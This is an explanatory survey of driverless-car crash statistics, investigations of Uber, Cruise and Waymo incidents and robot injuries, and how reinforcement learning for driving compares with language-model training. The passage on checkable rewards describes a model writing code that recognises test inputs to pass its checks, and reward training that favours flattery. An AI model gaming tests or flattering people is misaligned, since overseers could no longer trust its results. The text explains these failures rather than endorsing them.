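**Waymo supplies the mileage.** No federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, so both analyses calculate crash rates from a mileage figure that outsiders can't fully check. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its result still depends partly on Waymo's data. However, if Waymo's cars really crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold in the IIHS study and more than fivefold in its own comparison of injury crashes. Waymo also publishes the federal report number of each crash, so others can repeat the count. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and NHTSA can act against companies that don't, as it did when Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, failed to fully report a crash.

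**The roads are not typical.** Both comparisons leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for meaningful statistics, so they do not cover the problem reported in The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, which happened on motorways. The cities they cover also get almost no snow. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Severe injuries are less likely on slow roads. Waymo's location weighting should correct for part of this, since it compares driving in the same small areas, but it does not compare driving at the same time of day. This may make Waymo look worse, because crash rates are higher late at night and a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human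 crashes happened in the dark.

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction. It doesn't show whether the service makes a city safer overall, because empty trips between passengers also add traffic.

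The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo considers the average the right baseline for measuring how its cars change current conditions, and it has no reliable figure for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference, but the study did not isolate attentive drivers.

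**People help the cars remotely.** Waymo's cars can ask remote workers for advice, so their crash rate depends on both the software and those workers. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice and its cars truly autonomous. That addresses whether the cars should be called autonomous, but their crash rate still can't show how the software would do without help. Remote staff can also contribute to harm that crash counts don't include. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) reports that a remote worker asked for an officer's identification while a car blocked the road for more than three minutes.

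**The software keeps changing.** Waymo's total combines every software version since its driverless service began. Waymo defends this by saying that recent miles dominate the total, and that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology, or even different manufacturers. The mileage supports the first point, since about 82% of the miles (221 million of 271 million) came after the end of 2024. But a new version may behave differently from all earlier ones.

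Waymo can judge a new version sooner by counting all injury crashes than by counting only serious ones, because serious ones are rarer. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, by Waymo's benchmark, and its cars would have about seven at their past rate, so a version that had lost this advantage would soon be easy to detect. Human drivers would have only about two serious injury crashes over the same distance, so a version as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 12% chance of having none. Waymo could therefore publish injury crash rates for each major release without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles, though it would have to adjust for changes in where the cars drove.

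### What other operators publish

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not. NHTSA provides crash counts for other companies, but a count without miles can't show how dangerous a fleet is. For example, Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars. Those cars would have crashed about twice as often as the study's average human driver if they had driven 5 million miles, but half as often if they had driven 20 million.

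This applies to Tesla's robotaxis too. Tesla does publish crash rates for the supervised system in its customers' cars, but a human has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Those rates measure the driver and the system together, not how often the system would crash alone. IIHS warns that supervision has its own risks, because the task is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much.

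NHTSA (2026) sorted 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles, from July 2021 to June 2025, by type of crash, location and what the vehicle was doing beforehand. Regulators can use this to see which situations lead to crashes, but not which company's cars crash least per mile.

The crash reports are also hard to use. Companies redact part of nearly every description, and sometimes all of it, and they may file several reports on one crash. Since June 2025 they have not had to report most crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, unless their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. This removes many trivial incidents from the data, but total counts from before and after the change are not comparable. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage for each location, separated into driverless and supervised miles, and use the same injury scale as the police. They expect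 reading every description by hand to become impractical soon as fleets grow.

### What crash rates can't say about reinforcement learning

Waymo's crash rate covers its whole service, so readers can't tell from it how many crashes reinforcement learning prevented.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Waymo would have to run two versions of its software that differed only in whether they were trained with it, in the same cars and on the same streets. Suppose the version without reinforcement learning had Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and reinforcement learning cut that by a fifth. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles, almost twice as far as Waymo's driverless cars had driven in the five areas by June 2026. Engineers can make this comparison much faster in a simulator,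 but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces real crashes.

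## Investigations of single crashes and robot injuries

Investigators can sometimes identify which part of a driverless car failed in a crash, because the car records what it detected, what it predicted and what it tried to do. Engineers can't identify the failed part from a crash rate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes. NHTSA looks for safety defects and oversees recalls. For driverless cars, a recall often requires only a software update.

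### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with one Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It approached at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her after that.

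| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
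| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict where she would go. It usually treated her as stationary at first. If the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

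The car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, but within those limits the car could still have stopped in about 42 m. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the crash, when about 22 m remained.

The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The Volvo needed about 21 m to stop at full braking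 on that dry road, so it might just have stopped in time if it had braked that hard at once.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's supervision. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings of its operators. This operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

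Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

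After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber said the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). But Uber's engineers already knew the details of that crash, so this result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

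The discarded history, the one-second pause and the braking limits were design decisions. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise called the second impact unavoidable in a statement quoted by TipRanks, a financial news site. The car's software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging the woman and seriously injuring her.

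Pulling over is often the right response to a minor scrape, because a stopped car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. But here a person was under the car, so the safe response was to stay still. A test that ends at the first contact would not reveal this fault, however many collisions it simulated. Cruise did not say in its statement whether the software that misjudged the impact was learned or hand-written.

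The next day, Cruise briefed regulators and other officials. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those briefings. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but had not pointed out the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems sometimes stopped the video, and that Cruise showed journalists an incomplete version. According to InsideEVs, the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless taxi services, alleged that Cruise had withheld the video and information about the dragging from it.

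Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA.

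### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, reasoning in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

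Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed new software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. The new software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed, so tests of the previous version would not have revealed it.

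Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Doubts about the fix soon arose. In an email on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November, Topka (2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) wrote that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

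That can't explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading. The immediate mistake was human, although the software had needed help to recognise an ordinary school bus.

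In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The update may have corrected the fault Waymo identified, but it did not stop the cars from passing school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but schools were closed for part of that time.

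### Waymo's other recalls and investigations in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The error was in the decision to continue, not in the detection. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles.

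Construction zones on motorways proved harder. In April six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on one day. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to the cars failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended motorway driving, updated 3,871 cars in June and began returning them to motorways on 25 June.

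The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its motorways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then stopped motorway driving everywhere and recalled 4,488 vehicles. The public documents don't establish whether the June update failed to correct the original fault or a different fault produced similar behaviour.

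A second recall, filed on the same day in November, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software by 6 November.

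NHTSA is also investigating a collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries. Even a fast reaction may not prevent a collision when someone appears that suddenly, so the car's speed beforehand is very important. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators will examine whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. They will also examine what the car did after the impact, the stage at which Cruise's car caused further harm.

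### Injuries involving robots

Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots.

NIOSH investigated an early case in Michigan. In July 1984, a robot that unloaded a die-casting machine pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel safety pole, and he died five days later. He had entered the robot's working area while it was running, probably to clear away scrap metal. The robot was repeating a fixed program, so the failure was in site safety.

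At a Moscow tournament in July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Chess officials said the boy had made his move too soon. But children can be expected to reach across a chessboard early. A limit on the gripper's force, or a sensor that stopped the arm when it detected a hand, could have protected him. The officials' comments don't establish what the control software did.

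In November 2023 a robot in South Korea that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets crushed a man who was checking its sensor. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently mistaken him for a box. That would be a failure of perception, but he also had no effective protection from a robot that could still move. The news reports don't establish why the robot started moving or how its makers had built its vision system.

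### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Type of failure | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Perception, prediction, planning, human oversight | NTSB's final report |
| Cruise, 2023 | Perception of the impact, recovery, reporting | Cruise, its law firm and prosecutors |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, which led to a planning error | Waymo's recall report |
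| Waymo, Austin school bus, January 2026 | Human oversight | NTSB's preliminary account |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Not established | NHTSA's investigation is open |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Planning | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, construction zones, spring 2026 | Perception, planning | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not established | Waymo is still working on a fix |
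| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | Probably losing track of an instruction | Waymo's brief description |
| Michigan robot, 1984 | Site safety | NIOSH's investigation |
| Moscow chess robot, 2022 | Probably site safety | Officials' comments and video |
| South Korean robot, 2023 | Site safety, possibly perception | Press reports |

No one has established that a reward-trained policy caused any of these 12 cases. Investigators found other explanations for the Uber crash and the Michigan death. The public record doesn't show whether reward training caused the faults in Waymo's cars. Waymo trains its driving model partly with simulated rewards, and a badly balanced reward function could make a car give too much weight to blocking a bus or too little to a row of cones. A hand-written rule or a model trained on recordings could produce the same behaviour. Waymo left the space for the cause of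 the defect blank on its federal recall forms about school buses, floods and construction zones. It described the faulty behaviour elsewhere on the forms, but not how it had trained the software responsible.

To find out, an investigator would need the code, the training records and a way to replay each incident with a version of the software trained without reward. NHTSA can demand information from companies, but it does not usually publish their source code.

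The cases also don't reliably show how often each kind of failure happens. They became known because somebody was hurt, a bystander filmed the car or a company reported itself. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could document violations that might go unnoticed in another city. The 19 violations in Austin can't be converted to a failure rate, because the published documents don't include the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered there. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

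### How faults and fixes spread through a fleet

When one human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers usually don't. Suppose a given driver would misread 1% of road closures, and seven drivers judge the same closure independently. The chance that all seven get it wrong is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. Seven cars with identical software would all get it wrong at roughly 1% of closures, if they saw the same scene. In practice they arrive at different moments and in different traffic, so some may get it right when others don't. But seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May, and Uber's whole fleet of Volvos ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg.

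The usual confidence intervals for crash statistics assume that crashes happen independently, so they are too narrow if one shared fault can cause several crashes in a day.

A company can also correct a shared fault across its whole fleet. After its 2023 crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a collision. Waymo installed the school bus update on more than 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, and retraining that many human drivers would take far longer. However, Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known incident, and at two million miles a week the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time. An earlier update had introduced the fault, so updates can also spread new faults across a fleet.

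The fastest remedy is often to restrict where the cars drive. Waymo could keep its cars off flood-prone roads within a day because it only had to change its maps and operating rules, without any retraining. In November it also withdrew its cars from motorways, which protected road workers before engineers had a fix but took away a service that passengers had been using.

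## How the language-model pipeline differs, and where the two now meet

Companies that offer language models can also update the software for every user at once, so a fault or a correction can reach millions of people in a day. But developers train and test these models very differently from driving policies. The table compares a typical driving or robot policy trained by reward with a typical language model.

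| Stage | Driving or robot policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Simulated practice, sometimes with recordings of people | Text that people wrote, then scored answers |
| Starting point | Random parameters, or a policy that imitates people | A network pretrained on text |
| Reward | A formula for progress, collisions and rule-breaking | A model of human preferences, or an automatic check |
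| Length of task | Seconds to minutes, with several decisions a second | One answer, or hours of work with software tools |
| Speed of decision | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes for an answer |
| Undoing an action | Impossible after a collision | Easy for a draft, often impossible for a sent message |
| Model size | Often a few million parameters | Usually billions of parameters |
| Typical failures | Reward loopholes, simulator errors, misjudged people | False statements, flattery, answers that only satisfy the check |
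| Evaluation | Simulated drives, track tests, crashes per mile | Question sets, human comparisons, deliberate attempts to provoke harm |

When a language model writes a single answer, its environment is very simple. The next state is the text so far plus the token it has just chosen, so developers don't have to simulate friction or traffic, and the error e in the simulation lemma is zero. They can also restart from the same question as often as they like. The hard part is choosing the questions and scoring the answers. If the model browses websites or holds long conversations, developers also have to imitate websites and users, much as a driving simulator imitates traffic.

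### Learning from human preferences

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so developers often learn the reward from people. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to maximise

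average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer the model has written, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The reference model, ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises drift from it.

This penalty, averaged over the model's own answers, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cornelisse and colleagues used the same kind of divergence to keep their driving policies close to human driving, but with the roles of the two models exchanged. Their penalty was largest when the policy neglected actions that the human-trained network would take, whereas a language model's penalty is largest when it writes answers that the reference model would rarely write.

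If training finds the best possible policy, each answer's new probability is proportional to

ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B a probability of 10%, and the reward model scores them 1 and 3. The probability of B rises to 23% with β at 2, 45% with β at 1, and 86% with β at 0.5.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model learned mostly from answers like the reference model's, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. An answer a million times less probable than another under the reference model must score 13.8β higher to become equally probable. The penalty therefore works well against bizarre exploits, such as a string of nonsense that happens to score well, but poorly against flattery, which people write often and which is already fairly probable under the reference model.

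### Learning from checkable answers

For some tasks a program can supply the reward by comparing a maths answer with the known result, running tests on code, or applying the rules of a game. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one problem and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is based on this comparison, and usually also divides the advantages by the spread of the scores. It doesn't need a value function, because the group's average score estimates the expected result. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

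*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to choose good moves in a board game. Before training, the model forfeited 121 of its 160 games by writing an illegal or unreadable move. Afterwards it forfeited none of 154, and 77% of its moves in completed games were the best available. It drew all 16 games against one of the faster commercial models but lost 84 games to stronger ones. Training rewarded individual moves, and the skill carried over to whole games.

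An automatic check is still a proxy. If a program has to pass five tests, a model can write code that recognises the five inputs and returns the expected outputs. A driving simulator's collision check has a similar weakness, because it detects every contact but not a near miss in which a pedestrian had to jump out of the way.

### What the differences mean for safety

A driverless car has one job and an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds in which it must work. Testers can list those conditions and measure crashes per mile. No such list exists for a general language model, because people ask it for things as different as medical advice, computer code and help with a quarrel. The same chemistry answer may help a student and a poisoner. A company can count bad answers per million conversations, but somebody first has to decide which answers are bad. The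 company may also never learn of harm that happens later, such as a user taking the wrong dose of a medicine three days after a conversation.

Language models have more time for safety checks than cars do. A user hardly notices if a second model takes two seconds to check an answer, but a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in that time. A car's safety filter therefore has to be fast, and it can be because there is a formula for stopping distance, while nobody has a comparable formula for detecting harmful advice. A language model can also refuse a request, whereas a car on a motorway has to keep steering even if every choice is risky.

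Much of this advantage disappears when a language model works as an agent. It may delete files or send money before anyone reads its output. Developers can restore some of the delay by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, but that slows the agent down and works only if the person reads the requests carefully.

### Separate rules in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

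The AI Act leaves road vehicles almost entirely to vehicle law, under which an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to cars directly, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Since July 2026 machinery has had a similar exemption.

When a car or robot is built on a general-purpose model, the model's provider keeps its duties under the AI Act, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the rules for the product. The provider can't test its model in every machine someone might build with it, and a vehicle authority may know little about how the model was trained. The information the provider must pass on is therefore important for safety as well as compliance.

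### How a text-trained network moves a robot

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors like those it uses for words, so one network can process pictures and instructions together. To control a robot, the network must also output movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), RT-2, a 2023 model that introduced the term "vision-language-action", wrote its actions as text tokens. In this approach, designers divide the range of each movement into numbered bins, and the network learns to output the right number. If a gripper can move 1 m sideways and there are 256 bins, each bin covers about 4 mm.

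RT-2 was trained on robot recordings and web data together, which helped it use what it learned from the web to control a robot. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and produced only one to three actions a second.

Many newer models add a smaller network, the action expert, that produces continuous movements by flow matching. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action with random noise, and the expert learns to predict the noise minus the action. Suppose the demonstrated movement is 3 cm and the noise is 7 cm. Given the halfway mix, 5 cm, the expert should predict 7 − 3 = 4 cm. To generate an action for the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and subtracts a fraction of its prediction at each of a few steps, which here takes it from 7 cm back to 3 cm.

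The expert usually produces a "chunk" of future actions, so the robot can move smoothly while the large network computes. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoids, runs its vision-language part 10 times a second and sends 120 actions a second. But a robot that carries out a chunk without looking again can't react to a cup that has just slipped. It may also jerk when it starts a new chunk that follows a different plan. A method called real-time chunking computes the next chunk while the current one runs. It keeps the actions the robot is about to carry out and fits the rest smoothly onto them.

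It is hard to tell how much the original training on text and images contributes. Kadam and Parsa report that in experiments on π0.5, a well-known model, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and places mattered more for work in unfamiliar homes.

A robot controller that began as a language model may not take written instructions. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, adapted π0.5 for a contest in a household simulator. Their policy receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of a written instruction. This prevents misread instructions, but it also means users can't give the policy new ones. The team kept only 256 of the 257,152 entries in the model's vocabulary, to represent joint positions, and deleted 526 million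 unused parameters.

Developers can then use rewards to improve such a model, as Physical Intelligence did with RECAP. By then the two pipelines have largely merged, since the network learns first from text and images, then from human demonstrations, and finally from practice on a robot.

### Waymo's vision-language component

Waymo trained its vision-language component using Google's Gemini models and then fine-tuned it on driving data. Waymo reports that such models reason well about unusual scenes, but they respond too slowly for moment-to-moment control and their spatial reasoning is too weak for them to drive on their own. The component therefore only gives the path planner hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a crash scene, while a faster network handles immediate reactions. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists text prompts among the whole model's inputs and written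 rationales among its internal signals.

Waymo had also studied a more direct design, EMMA, which Vanhoucke presents in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. This Gemini-based model takes in images and text and outputs the points the car should drive through. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, EMMA was a research prototype, and Waymo's commercial cars now run on a model trained end to end.

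That is compatible with Waymo's criticism of purely end-to-end systems. During training, corrections pass through Waymo's whole model, as they do in an end-to-end network, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which the validation layer can check before the car moves. Waymo describes that layer as "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it can't be a simple hand-written filter that has been formally proven correct. Waymo has not said how often the vision-language hints change the car's path.

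### Robots that language models command

Google DeepMind divides a robot's work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that can move a whole humanoid, including its legs and five-fingered hands. A second Gemini model plans the task, gives the action model one step at a time and uses video to detect when each step is done. A smaller version of the action model runs on the robot and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body.

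The planner has to know when a step is finished. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five levels of progress. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. When it had to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which could easily overfill a cup.

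Hansen and Xu also report that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work after the person had left. The planner's speed matters too. In the earlier example of a person walking towards a moving arm, the robot had to start reacting when the person was 1.1 m away. If the decision took one second longer, that distance would grow to 3.7 m, so a conventional distance sensor is still a better final safeguard than the planner.

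Some researchers have left out the trained action model. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra chooses each movement of a robot's hand. The model receives camera images and requests a movement of up to 20 cm, which a conventional controller carries out by moving the joints. The model then receives the result and chooses the next step. The researchers did not retrain the model, but they put demonstrations of the tasks in its prompt.

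| Simulated test | GPT-6 Astra | A policy trained on robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks in altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Work with two arms (RoboTwin 2.0) | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| Tasks that need touch (UniVTAC) | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Memory, precision and long tasks (RoboDojo) | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| A humanoid with fingered hands (RoboCasa GR1) | 19.0% | 60.5% |

The scores are impressive for a model not built to control robots, but the model did far worse with fingered hands, which have many more joints to coordinate. It also had trouble with movements that combine turning and shifting, such as steering a long bar through a narrow gap. On 36 such scenes, it succeeded 4 times without a demonstration and 18 times with one.

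On a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and 20 of 25 after one. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the demonstrations probably helped. But each task had only five attempts per condition. Even Astra's five successes out of five at placing a block show only that its success rate on that task is at least 55%, at 95% confidence.

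Astra was also slow, averaging 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as the trained policies. In the team's smaller tests it needed roughly 20 to 30 movements per attempt, which suggests about 20 seconds per movement. That delay is acceptable in a simulator or when moving a block on a table, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 400 m in that time. Waymo's finding about speed therefore still holds for a much newer model.

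Larchenko and colleagues used Astra where their own policy was weak. On 14 of the 100 household tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 and the policy 0.108, on a scale where 1 means every goal was met. The agent had practised on other versions of the same tasks and started each attempt with a record of that practice. The team chose those 14 tasks because Astra had done better on them in trials, so the result doesn't show that it would outperform the policy across all 100.

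### Language models in games

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) presents a Gemini-based agent that follows spoken or written requests in three-dimensional games. The agent can also practise without new human examples, with Gemini suggesting tasks and scoring the attempts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games*, it still struggles with tasks that take many steps and remembers only a short stretch of play. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were far stronger players, but each could play only one game.

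Chess allows a more exact comparison. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten general language models play each other, with 40 games for each pair. A model receives the position and the earlier moves as text but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it gets three more tries before it loses the game. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among these early-2026 models, with a rating of 1,325. The weakest model's rating is set at zero, so these ratings can't be compared with those of human players. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the contest to ten games, including poker, bargaining and a team word game.

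*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) trained a language model called Queen on the results of chess search. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 on a scale tied to ratings on the chess site Lichess. Its final rating was more than 450 points above that of the Gemini model in the same test. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so it could easily be 100 points off. Queen remained weaker than Leela, a specialised chess program that learned by self-play.

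Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* stated in 2025 that specialised programs such as AlphaZero would beat every leading language model. The Queen result is consistent with this, though it also shows how much a language model can gain from another program's search. AlphaGo Zero's network improved in much the same way, by learning to predict what its own search would find.

### The debate over learning from experience

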